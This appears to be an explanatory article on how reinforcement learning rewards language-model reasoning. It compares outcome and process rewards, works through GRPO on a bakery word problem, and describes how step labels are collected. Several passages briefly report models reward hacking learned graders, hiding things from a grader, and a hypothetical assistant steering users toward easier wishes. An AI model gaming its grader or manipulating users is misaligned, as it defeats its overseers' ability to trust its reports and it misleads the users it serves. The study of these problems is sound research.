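# Training AI models with graded reasoning, and finding out which reasoning was rewarded

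## How a grade on reasoning changes a model

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its developers first train it to predict existing text. Many then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Most leading models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a developer can score the answer, the reasoning or both.

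The method first spread as a way of making chatbots more helpful. Around 2022, companies began to train a scoring model on human preferences and then train the chatbot to earn high scores from it. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) dates a second phase to 2023–2025, when developers found that checking only the final answer during training could lead a model to produce long chains of reasoning. The best-known results are DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o1. A model usually receives a single number as the reward for all its reasoning on a problem, which takes about 500 tokens for school maths and can exceed 30,000 for a hard competition problem.

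### One problem in five steps

A bakery bakes 12 trays of 8 rolls, sells 70 rolls and packs the rest in bags of two. How many bags does it fill? A model might write:

1. There are 12 trays with 8 rolls on each.
2. 12 × 8 = 96, so the bakery makes 96 rolls.
3. Multiplying 8 × 12 would give the same number.
4. 96 − 70 = 26, so 26 rolls are left.
5. 26 ÷ 2 = 13, so the rolls fill 13 bags.

Answer: 13.

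The model in training is called the *policy*. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the question and the text so far. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at the task, from the first token to the final answer. The five numbered lines are the *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought. The *internal computation* is the numerical processing in the network that produces each token, which the trace may or may not describe.

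The *grader* is the person or program that gives the score used as the reward. For the bakery problem, a few lines of code can compare the last number with 13. Other tasks need a human judge, a reward model trained on human judgments, or a second language model told what to look for. An *outcome reward* depends only on the final answer. A *process reward* depends on the steps, and it often comes from a *process reward model* (PRM), a model trained to score each step. A grader that scores steps could well give full marks to step 3 above, which is true but useless, whereas a grader that scores outcomes would ignore it.

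### From a score to an update

Write $\theta$ for the policy's parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers in the network, and $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ for the probability that the policy gives token $y_t$ after question $x$ and the earlier tokens $y_{<t}$. Training tries to raise $J(\theta)$, the average reward over all the rollouts the policy might produce, each weighted by its probability. Nobody can sum over every possible text. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, set out the standard way round this. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, and this identity turns the impossible sum into an average that a sample of rollouts can estimate. The logarithm also splits a rollout's probability into a sum with one term per token. The result is the policy gradient:

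$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $A_t$ is the *advantage*, which measures how much better the rollout or step scored than some baseline. The algorithm then moves the parameters a small distance $\alpha$ along the estimated gradient:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \sum_t A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

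For each token the policy generated, the algorithm finds the parameter change that would most steeply raise that token's log-probability and applies it in proportion to the advantage. A negative advantage reverses the change, and an advantage of zero removes it.

Why use an advantage and not the raw reward? A score of 0.7 could be a triumph on a hard question or a stumble on an easy one. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the token chosen leaves the average gradient as it was, because the probabilities of all possible tokens always sum to one, and a good baseline makes the estimate much less noisy. Older methods such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) train a second network, often about as large as the policy, to predict the expected reward. DeepSeek did away with that network in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The policy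 attempts the same question $G$ times, and the other attempts supply the baseline. Rollout $i$, with reward $r_i$, gets the advantage

$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

and with an outcome reward every token in the rollout gets that same value. DeepSeek sampled 64 rollouts per question and raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%.

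Four rollouts of the bakery problem are enough to do the calculation by hand. Steps 1 and 3 have the same wording in all four, and the rollouts differ as follows.

| Rollout | Step 2 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 × 8 = 96 | 96 − 70 = 26 | 26 ÷ 2 = 13 | 1 | +1 |
| B | 12 × 8 = 98 | 98 − 70 = 26 | 26 ÷ 2 = 13 | 1 | +1 |
| C | 12 × 8 = 96 | 96 − 70 = 26 | 26 ÷ 2 = 12 | 0 | −1 |
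| D | 12 × 8 = 86 | 86 − 70 = 16 | 16 ÷ 2 = 8 | 0 | −1 |

The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.5. Each reward lies 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1, −1. (This is the population standard deviation, which divides by four. Code that divides by three gets about ±0.87.)

Rollout B reached 13 through two mistakes that cancel, and the update reinforces it exactly as much as A. All four rollouts share the same text up to "12 × 8 =". If each product is one token and the four traces are equally long, A pushes 96 up at that point and C pushes it down by the same amount, while B pushes 98 up and D pushes 86 down. Each push also affects the other tokens, since the probabilities must sum to one, but these side effects cancel because the advantages sum to zero. Together, the four rollouts raise 98, which is wrong, relative to 96, which is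 right.

The policy gradient still points the right way on average. A policy that writes 98 will usually go on to a wrong answer, so over enough groups the failures should outweigh one lucky recovery. But Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue in *InT* that noise can obscure the signal in traces of hundreds of steps, because steps that contributed nothing become more likely when the rollout succeeds and correct steps become less likely when a later step goes wrong. Hard problems also produce groups with no correct rollout, which made up more than 80% of their groups on a set of Olympiad-level questions at the start of training. Every reward in such a group equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing.

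Nearly unanimous groups have the opposite effect. For $k$ successes in $n$ rollouts, *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) gives the advantage of a success as $\sqrt{(n-k)/k}$ and that of a failure as $-\sqrt{k/(n-k)}$. Two successes in four rollouts give the ±1 in the table. One success in 32 gets about +5.6, while each failure gets about −0.18, so if the lone success was a fluke like B, it gets far more weight than any other rollout in the group. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) traces one bias to dividing by the standard deviation, which weights questions differently according to their difficulty, and a second to GRPO's averaging over each rollout's length.

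DeepSeek also tried a process reward, in which a PRM scores every step. The algorithm normalises all the step scores in the group together, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and every later one. If each line in the table is judged on its own arithmetic, with 1 for a sound step and 0 for a faulty one, sixteen of the twenty steps score 1, so the mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4. The normalised score is then +0.5 for a sound step and −2 for a faulty one. The 98 in rollout B now has an advantage of −3 instead of +1. But the correct 96 in rollout C still gets −0.5, because its total includes the −2 for the mistake in step 5.

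Working systems slow the policy's change in two ways. The first compares each token's probability under the updated policy with its probability when the policy wrote it, and stops pushing the probability further once the ratio leaves a narrow band. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) gives this band as about 20% either way. The second penalises drift from a reference copy of the model. Neither adds information about which tokens deserved the reward. The updated policy then writes the next batch of rollouts, so a habit that gained probability in one round turns up more often in the next and has more chances to earn reward.

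### What the update reaches

These formulas take the gradient with respect to $\theta$, the network's parameters. The algorithm works backwards from each token through the layers of the network and adjusts the parameters that affect the token's probability. Those same parameters are also used in other tasks. The formula treats the trace only as a list of tokens, so the calculation is the same whether or not the trace is a true account of how the network got to its answer.

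The network may have produced the 13 at the end of rollout A by halving the 26 it had just written. It may also have worked out 13 before it wrote step 1, or relied on a pattern from its training data, in which exercises of this kind tend to have small whole-number answers. The tokens, the reward and the advantage would be the same in each case, but the gradient would affect different parameters. Training may strengthen whichever computation made the rewarded tokens likely, whether or not the trace describes it.

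In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argued that reward is best seen as something that reshapes a network's processing, not as a goal the network comes to hold. He originally wrote that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, but in November 2022 he withdrew that wording as "not true in general". The formula supports this correction, because a parameter changes if changing it would raise the token's log-probability, whether or not it helped produce the token. For example, a component that was working against the token gets weaker, and a route that had contributed little can get stronger.

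A later essay, *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), keeps the part of the idea that still holds. It defines a cognitive pattern as a computation inside the AI that influences its actions, and treats reinforcement learning as a process that selects these patterns by the behaviour they cause, so patterns that cause the same behaviour in training do equally well. For example, a general drive towards reward and a set of narrow habits, one for each type of task, could both earn the maximum reward in training but cause different behaviour afterwards. This selection model can be used to reason about what training favours, but it does not establish which pattern any actual network contains.

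The policy's existing behaviour also limits what a reward can strengthen. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained several models to produce a particular film quotation and rewarded only the exact string. A model that already produced it about 3.5% of the time made no progress for about 40 steps, then learned the task. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned it. When the reward gave partial credit for near misses, training could teach behaviour that the starting model almost never showed. An all-or-nothing outcome reward therefore mostly strengthens habits the model already has, good or bad.

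### The black-box problem

A developer who has run this procedure knows the rewards and can read the traces. Finding out what the rewards taught is the *black-box problem*, and it comes apart into three questions:

- Which steps earned the reward?
- What did the grader respond to?
- Which internal computation did the reward strengthen?

Working out how much each step contributed to the outcome is called *credit assignment*. Reading the traces more carefully does not always settle it. In an example Zhang constructs, a hidden coin toss decides which of two actions an agent takes, and every recorded attempt succeeds. The record doesn't include what the other action would have earned under the same toss, so it is equally consistent with the first action raising the expected reward by a half and with lowering it by a half. Even with the text, actions and outcomes, then, it can be impossible to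 tell whether a step helped or hurt. Finding out requires going back to the same state, trying the other action and comparing the results, which takes a lot of work for one step and far more for thousands.

Anyone can see what the bakery grader rewards by reading the line of code that looks for 13. It is harder to tell what a language model rewards when it scores reasoning. It may give a trace nine out of ten because the steps follow from each other, or because the trace is long, confident and neatly numbered, and the score does not show which. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that strong rewards for format can teach a model to put perfect formatting around wrong reasoning. A rise in test scores also does not show that the grader's criterion caused the improvement. Clay and colleagues found that even random rewards can improve a model's results when the training questions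 are narrow and the model already tends to answer them correctly. On a broad mix of questions, random rewards made the models worse.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) asks whether training creates new features inside the network, meaning patterns of activity that stand for something, or only amplifies and suppresses existing ones. The evidence so far is mixed. Of the studies collected in *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), one found that further training strengthened a circuit the model already used to keep track of objects in a text. Another found that training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers left an old ability in place and built a route around it. Even a perfect grader of steps would not settle the question, because it would mark 12 × 8 = 96 as sound whether the network multiplied or recalled the product from a times table.

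## Deciding whether to grade the answer, the steps or both

The grader can only reward what its designer chose to grade. Most designers start with the final answer, because it is the easiest thing to check, and begin grading the steps when a right answer is not enough.

### Grading only the answer

An outcome reward scores only the final result, however the model reached it. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, this way. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a program that compared each maths answer with the known solution and ran each piece of code against a set of tests. The model earned a second, equally weighted reward for putting its reasoning between the required tags, but the content of the reasoning did not affect the score. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek chose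 this design partly because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover.

An outcome reward gives no credit for qualities of the trace that don't affect the answer. R1-Zero's reasoning, for example, was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. When DeepSeek trained R1, it added a reward equal to the share of words in the trace that were in the target language, even though this slightly reduced performance. An outcome reward also gives no credit to a long attempt that is sound until the last step, and full credit to a fluke like rollout B in the bakery example.

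Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) write in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* that grading the answer suits tasks with a reliable and complete check. They give the example of chip design, where an engineer can reward a layout for low power consumption and small area without knowing how to produce one, but grading each design decision would take detailed expert knowledge.

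### Grading every step

A process reward grades the reasoning. Judging each step of the four bakery rollouts by its own arithmetic, as before, gives these totals.

| Rollout | Answer (13 is right) | Sound steps | Steps before the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13 | 5 of 5 | 5 |
| B | 13 | 3 of 5 | 1 |
| C | 12 | 4 of 5 | 4 |
| D | 8 | 4 of 5 | 1 |

If the reward were just the share of sound steps, rollout D would score higher than rollout B, although D's answer is wrong and B's is right. D makes one mistake, and its later steps follow soundly from the wrong number. *BoT-GRPO* (2026) uses a stricter rule for AIME problems, giving zero to every step after the first wrong one. Under that rule, C keeps credit for four steps, while B and D keep it only for the first. The method also rewards the final answer, so training still favors reaching the right one.

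But what makes a step good? It can be *correct*, meaning that it is true and follows from what came before. Or it can make *progress*, meaning that it raises the chance of reaching the right answer. Write $p_t$ for the probability that the policy will finish with the right answer, given the question and the first $t$ steps. The progress made by step $t$ is then

$$\Delta_t = p_t - p_{t-1}$$

Suppose the policy has a 60% chance of solving the bakery problem before step 2 and a 90% chance once it has written 96. Step 3, the correct but useless remark about 8 × 12, leaves the chance at 90%, so its progress is zero. Rewarding such remarks for being correct encourages padding, since one more true remark would raise rollout C's share of sound steps from 4 in 5 to 5 in 6.

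A step can also be wrong but harmless. Uesato and colleagues asked a model how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly worked out that he uses six masks a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and gave the right answer, 12. A grader that checks whether each step is correct should mark the second step down, but one that checks for progress may have no reason to, because the mistake did not stop the model from using the right numbers.

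Progress also depends on which policy has to finish the problem. A step towards an elegant but difficult proof might help a strong model but cause a weak one to fail, and its value can change as training changes the policy. The step's correctness doesn't change with the policy, but it doesn't measure whether the step was worth taking.

In practice, graders often combine correctness and progress. Uesato and colleagues asked people to mark the first step that either stated something incorrect or had to be undone before the model could reach the solution. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2026), by Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, describes some PRMs that predict correctness, others that predict progress, and one, BiRM, that estimates both the correctness of the steps so far and the chance of future success.

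### The 2022 comparison

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first comprehensive comparison of grading answers and grading steps on a task in ordinary language. They used GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and started every model from the same 70-billion-parameter language model. R1-Zero later solved 95.9% of a much harder set of competition problems, so the error rates are now of historical interest. The design is still useful because the researchers measured the reasoning separately from the answers.

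To train on outcomes, the researchers showed the model five worked examples, had it write 96 solutions to each training problem and kept those with the right final answer. They then trained the model to imitate these solutions and repeated the cycle. This procedure is called expert iteration and doesn't use the policy gradient. To train on the process, they trained another model to imitate the human-written solutions that come with GSM8K.

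They also built two reward models, both of which read the steps. They trained the outcome-supervised one on labels for whether each solution ended in the right answer, and the process-supervised one on human judgments of whether the steps so far were correct. At test time, each policy generated 96 solutions, and they chose among these by majority vote or with a reward model. In some runs they also used a reward model to choose the solutions, or the individual steps, on which to train the policy.

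*Final-answer error* is the share of test problems that the model got wrong. *Reasoning error* is the share of correctly answered problems where people found at least one wrong step in the solution. Two people judged each solution for 200 problems per model.

| What the policy trained on | What chose the final solution | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own solutions with right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
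| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Own solutions with right answers | Outcome-supervised model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Outcome-supervised model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Process-supervised model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Own solutions chosen by the outcome-supervised model | Outcome-supervised model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human-written solutions, then steps chosen by the process-supervised model | Process-supervised model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

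The first two rows have almost the same final-answer error, but the model trained on outcomes has a much higher reasoning error, averaging 19.8% against 11.4%. The reasoning figures are noisy because the two judges often disagreed. If a mistake counts only when both judges saw it, the rates fall to 7.9% and 4.8%. If one judge is enough, they rise to 31.7% and 18.0%. The outcome-trained model does worse under either rule, so the direction of the difference is more certain than its size.

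Grading answers required much less labelling than grading steps. For outcome training, people supplied an answer of one to four tokens per question, while full written solutions ran to hundreds of tokens. For the process-supervised reward model, people judged 1,560 solutions to 530 problems, producing 9,856 step labels. These totals exclude about a fifth of the data, which the researchers discarded because annotators disagreed too often or the problems were ambiguous.

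The policy in the sixth row complicates the choice because it reached a reasoning error of 5.5% without any human labels on steps. Its reward model had learned only to predict whether the answer would be right, yet its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a network can recognise a sound step more easily than it can work out the answer. The reward model's score is a process reward because it depends on the steps, even though the training labels came from outcomes.

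The result may not carry over to other subjects. In maths, a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so the two kinds of feedback tend to agree. Elsewhere, bad conduct can improve the outcome. For example, an assistant rewarded for the user's overall satisfaction could increase its reward by nudging the user towards wishes that are easier to satisfy. Uesato and colleagues argue that grading each action separately removes this incentive, because a later change in the user's wishes would not raise the reward for the action that caused it. They could not test this argument on GSM8K. They also recommend process feedback where people need to rely on the reasoning. In teaching, for instance, a wrong step in an explanation could mislead a student even if the answer is right.

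### DeepSeek's objections and the replies

DeepSeek tried process reward models while developing R1 and gave three reasons for abandoning them:

- It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labelling does not scale.
- A learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it costs computing power and complicates the whole process.

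The third reason applies to learned graders in general. DeepSeek also avoided learned *outcome* graders on reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in long training runs. DeepSeek did not conclude that step rewards cannot work. Its PRM was good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but its benefit in training was small relative to the extra computation it required.

Several groups have since returned to step rewards. They generally argue, as Zheng and colleagues put it, that one score is a coarse signal for a long chain of reasoning. Step scores can show where a mistake occurred, and they still give the policy something to learn from when right answers are rare.

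*The Imitation Game* (2026) addresses the first objection by instructing the model to mark where each step begins. This gives the grader units to score, although a model could still put several inferences in one step or spread one inference over several.

The second objection is weakest where software can check the steps. *The Imitation Game* builds its problems from computer programs and uses their multi-step structure to score partly correct reasoning between 0 and 1. For agents that write and run code, a failed execution is feedback on a step, and Dai, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Group Verification-based Policy Optimization for Interactive Coding Agents*, argue that ignoring it makes the advantage of each step inaccurate. Maths also has public step labels, produced by people in PRM800K and by software in Math-Shepherd. Other subjects have fewer such resources, and the two established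 PRMs that *The Imitation Game* used for comparison were trained only on maths, which limited their value on its other reasoning tasks. For code, Ye, Zhang and colleagues, in *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, name the cost of building a dataset of step labels as the main obstacle.

The third objection has proved harder to answer. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, trained policies against existing PRMs and saw the reward go on rising while accuracy fell. They blame step scores that have no clear connection to the final answer. In their alternative, a model estimates $h_t$, the probability that step $t$ puts the right answer out of reach, given that no earlier step has done so. The reward for the step is

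$$r_t = \log(1-h_t)$$

The probability of completing all $T$ steps without ruining the solution is the product of the terms $(1-h_t)$, so the rewards add up to the logarithm of that probability. A step with a 10% risk of ruining the solution gets a reward of about −0.105, and a step with no risk gets zero. No step can score above zero, so adding true but useless remarks cannot raise the total.

This is a reward for progress, and it tolerates some errors. The training method assumes that a solution with the right answer contains no fatal step, so it would treat the 98 in rollout B as safe. In the experiments, a policy trained on these rewards did about as well as one trained on checked answers, and the reward was harder to hack than the older PRMs.

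### Counting the steps only when the answer is right

A designer who has a reliable check on the answer can use it to protect the step reward. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior-GRPO*, did this for programming problems. Their reward has three parts:

$$R = R^f + R^o + R^o R^t$$

The format reward $R^f$ is 1 if the response has the required layout, and the outcome reward $R^o$ is 1 only if the program passes every test. A learned model sets the reasoning reward $R^t$, from 0 to 1, by scoring the whole trace for qualities such as factual accuracy and logical rigour. Because $R^t$ is multiplied by $R^o$, the response gets no reasoning reward if the program fails any test.

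With the gate, a failing program can earn at most 1, while a passing program in the right format earns between 2 and 3. Without it, a failing program with perfect marks for reasoning would earn 2, the same as a passing program whose reasoning scored zero.

The gate matters most on hard problems, where every attempt may fail. Suppose four failing programs get reasoning scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. Without the gate, GRPO would give them advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, and the policy would learn to produce reasoning that scores well but accompanies failing programs. With the gate, their rewards are equal, so the advantages are all zero.

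We can apply the same formula to the bakery rollouts, using the share of sound steps as the reasoning score. Without the format reward, which is the same for all four, A earns 2, B earns 1.6, and C and D earn 0. The advantages are about +1.21, +0.77, −0.99 and −0.99. A now gets a stronger push than B, which an outcome reward could not achieve. But the score covers the whole trace and doesn't identify the bad step, so the wrong 98 still gets +0.77, while the correct 96 gets a net push of only +0.22 from A and C together.

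If all four programs pass, they receive the same outcome reward, so GRPO has no differences to learn from, whereas the gated reward can still score one trace above another. Fan and colleagues count this as an advantage, but it also means that the learned grader alone determines the direction of the update. Reasoning scores of 0.52, 0.52, 0.48 and 0.48 would again produce advantages of ±1, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The gate stops a policy from earning reward by polishing the reasoning behind failed programs, but a policy whose programs already pass can still learn to write reasoning that the grader scores highly, or to hide things from it.

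On a 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy across several programming benchmarks was 54.9% with outcome and format rewards and 57.4% with the gated reasoning reward. Fan and colleagues also tried a softer gate, which multiplied the reasoning score by the share of tests passed. It did consistently worse over the first 500 training steps, which they attribute to the policy exploiting unreliable scores for the reasoning behind faulty programs. The gated reward also raised average maths accuracy from 48.0% to 51.5%, but this evidence is weaker than it looks, because accuracy on MATH-500 stayed at 83.0% and the gain on AIME, from 26.7% to 33.3%, amounts to two more problems out of 30.

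These experiments do not settle the dispute with DeepSeek, because the conditions were so different. Fan and colleagues limited outputs to about 4,000 tokens and note that stronger reasoning models would need more than 30,000. DeepSeek's R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps and could write up to 65,536 tokens per attempt. A learned grader of reasoning would have to resist exploitation for much longer at that scale.

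### Scoring the whole response with a rubric

Many tasks have no single right answer to check. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of creative writing, open-ended questions and complex work by agents. For such tasks, a designer can write a rubric, a list of criteria, and ask a person or a language model to score the whole response against it.

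Suppose the bakery wants to answer a customer who complained about stale rolls. The rubric might award points for an apology, the correct refund and a polite tone. A letter that also truthfully explained what went wrong would earn no extra points.

The designer must decide whether the judge sees the reasoning trace as well as the final answer. DeepSeek did both when it trained R1 on general requests. It graded helpfulness on the final summary alone, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. It graded safety on the whole response, to catch harmful content in the reasoning too, using a grader trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. R1 is known for outcome rewards, but parts of its training also rewarded the reasoning text for being safe and for keeping to one language. DeepSeek used the learned preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps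 in its second stage of reinforcement learning, because it found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

Limiting what a judge can see is also useful when grading something other than the reasoning trace. When *BoT-GRPO* grades web page components, one judge sees the user's request and a picture of the finished component, but not the code. It can then mark down poor spacing or illegible text without the tidiness of the code affecting the score.

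The table compares the options, with step grading split according to what counts as a good step.

| What the designer grades | What earns reward | What goes unpaid | Where it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | The right result by any route | Sound work that ends in a mistake | Maths, code and other tasks with a complete check |
| Every step, for correctness | True and well-founded steps, even useless ones | Choosing a promising route | Teaching, and other work where people rely on the reasoning |
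| Every step, for progress | Steps that make the right answer likelier | True remarks that change nothing | Long problems where right answers are rare |
| Steps, only if the answer is right | Right results, with a bonus for well-rated reasoning | Good steps in failed attempts | Tasks with a strict check and many passing attempts |
| Whole response, by rubric | Whatever the criteria list | Any merit missing from the list | Writing, advice and open-ended questions |

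## Collecting the labels and tasks

To train a grader of reasoning steps, a developer needs examples of good and bad steps, often hundreds of thousands. People can label the steps, a program can estimate the labels by finishing each solution many times, or another language model can judge them. The developer also needs tasks for the reinforcement learning itself, and a faulty task can make the reward unreliable even when the grader is good.

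### Labels from people

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let’s Verify Step by Step*, built PRM800K, OpenAI's public set of human step labels. A model fine-tuned from GPT-4 wrote solutions to problems from MATH, one step per line, and people gave each step one of three labels:

- *Positive*: the step is correct and reasonable.
- *Negative*: the step is incorrect or unreasonable.
- *Neutral*: the step is ambiguous, for example because it is subtly misleading, or valid but a poor suggestion.

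The neutral label lets the researchers decide later whether to count those steps as good or bad. It also covers steps that are true but make no progress. One problem in the released data asks for the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. The labeller marked the model's first line neutral because it only restated the goal. The third line began "200,000 = 2⁵ × 10⁴", which is false (the product is 320,000), and the labeller marked it negative. By the same standard, the remark about 8 × 12 in the bakery problem would probably be neutral.

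Labellers stopped at the first negative step. In bakery rollout B, only steps 1 and 2 would get labels. This rule keeps the work manageable because someone without an answer key has to find the first mistake anyway to know that a solution is wrong. It also spares labellers from deciding how to label 86 − 70 = 16 in rollout D, which is correct arithmetic on a wrong number.

The training set contains about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, or roughly 11 labels per solution. OpenAI screened its labellers with 30 test questions and mixed in solutions with known labels to check their work.

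Lightman and colleagues selected the 75,000 solutions rather than sampling them at random. Because a grader learns little from a solution with an obvious mistake, they mostly showed people *convincing wrong-answer solutions*, which the current PRM scored highly even though the final answer was wrong. The PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each of these. The researchers retrained the PRM several times during the collection, so the choice of solutions kept changing.

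Repeating the collection with random solutions would have cost too much, so "Let's Verify Step by Step" simulated the comparison, using its finished PRM in place of the human labellers to train smaller models. Choosing convincing solutions made each label about 2.6 times as useful as choosing at random. Retraining the model that selected solutions along the way, as in the real collection, was unstable in the simulation and brought no improvement.

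To test the finished PRM, the researchers generated up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out problems and used different methods to pick one. The PRM picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained only on whether answers were right and 69.6% for a majority vote. Today's models score far higher, but the comparison is still a useful test of the labels.

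The comparison was uneven because the two reward models learned from different solutions, and the outcome-trained one had about ten times as many. The researchers therefore trained smaller models on identical solutions, again using the large PRM to supply the labels, and step labels gave better results at every dataset size. Even for labels covering whole solutions, using the large PRM worked better than checking the final answer, because it could reject solutions like rollout B that reach the right answer through bad reasoning. These experiments tested how well a reward model chooses between finished solutions. The researchers deliberately left out the next step, training a policy on its scores.

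### Labels from sampled continuations

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the labeller with a language model that finishes the solution. To label step $i$, the program gives this *completer* the question and the solution up to and including that step. The completer writes $N$ continuations, and the label is the share that reach the reference answer $a^*$:

$$\hat p_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[a_j=a^*]$$

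Here $a_j$ is the final answer of continuation $j$, and the bracket equals 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't. The formula estimates the probability $p_t$ used earlier to define progress, but with the completer in place of the policy. Wang and colleagues call this the *soft* estimate. Their *hard* estimate is 1 if at least one continuation succeeds and 0 if none does.

Suppose a new rollout of the bakery problem is correct through step 3, but step 4 is "96 − 70 = 36". The completer writes eight continuations from the end of step 3, and six of them reach 13. It writes eight more from the end of step 4. Six use the 36 and get the wrong answer, while two correct the subtraction and reach 13. The soft estimate falls from 0.75 to 0.25, which correctly places the error at step 4.

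How far can a developer trust that drop? The standard error of each estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{N}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.75\times0.25}{8}}\approx0.15$$

and the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, about 0.22. A drop of 0.5 is therefore about 2.3 standard errors, and probably real. But a drop of one success in eight, or 0.125, could easily be chance. Reducing the standard error of the difference to 0.05 would take about 150 continuations per step. The formula is also too optimistic at the extremes. If all eight continuations succeed, it gives an error of zero, yet a step with only an 80% chance of success produces eight out of eight about one time in six.

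The hard estimate gives both steps a 1 because at least one continuation succeeded after each, so it misses the mistake. A grader trained on these labels would learn to mark 96 − 70 = 36 as correct. Sampling more continuations makes this error more likely. If each continuation has a 25% chance of recovering from a bad step, the chance that at least one recovers is 68% with four continuations and 90% with eight.

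This fits what Wang and colleagues found when they labelled 160 steps from GSM8K by hand. The hard estimate matched their labels 86% of the time with four continuations. With more continuations, it matched less often, while the soft estimate kept getting closer to the human labels. They still trained their PRM on hard estimates because two-way labels fit the usual training software, and they found that the choice made little difference to the resulting grader.

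The method needs no human labellers, but it uses a lot of computation. With eight continuations per step, a ten-step solution needs 80 continuations. If each one writes only the steps that remain, they total 360 steps, as much text as 36 more solutions.

Wang and colleagues labelled about 440,000 solutions this way. Training a 7-billion-parameter model against the resulting PRM raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 77.9% to 84.1%, compared with 81.8% for a reward model trained on outcomes. Their PRM also beat one trained on PRM800K at picking solutions to MATH problems. This may be because there were four times as many sampled labels as human ones, and because the sampled labels were for solutions by the kind of model being tested, while the human labels were for solutions by GPT-4. The result therefore doesn't show that the sampled labels were more accurate.

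The quality of the labels also depends on the completer's size and training data. Larger completers gave better labels, and a completer did markedly worse when the researchers removed the test questions from its training data. A developer may therefore get the poorest labels on the new problems where a grader would be most useful.

### How sampled labels differ from human ones

A good completer can reach the right answer despite a bad step, as in the bakery example, and a weak one can get the answer wrong by making a mistake after a good step. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, call the resulting labeling errors false positives and false negatives. They measured the combined effect by comparing hard estimates with the human labels in PRM800K's test set. Across seven completers, the two agreed on only 61% to 67% of steps.

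This is well below Wang and colleagues' 86%, but their sample was small and came from easier problems. Using a bigger completer did not solve the problem. General-purpose completers with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters all produced worse labels than maths completers with 1.5 or 7 billion.

Part of this disagreement comes from using a measure of progress as a label for correctness. In the bakery example, 0.25 may be a good estimate of the chance of recovering from 96 − 70 = 36, even though the subtraction is wrong.

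Xie and colleagues first addressed the false positives. They used a language model to check whether each successful continuation reached the answer by explicitly correcting the step being labeled. If it did, they counted it as a failure for that step. In the bakery example, both successes after step 4 would become failures, and the soft and hard estimates would fall to zero. For the completer they used to build their training data, this raised agreement with the human labels from 66.5% to 69.3%.

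The same check can't find false negatives, because a later mistake doesn't show whether the step before it was correct. To correct these, the researchers trained a PRM on the filtered labels and used it to rescore the training steps. They replaced a label with the PRM's score whenever the two differed by more than a threshold. For example, a correct step labeled 0 that the PRM scored 0.85 would get a new label of 0.85. They then retrained the PRM and repeated the process, lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.2 and then 0.1.

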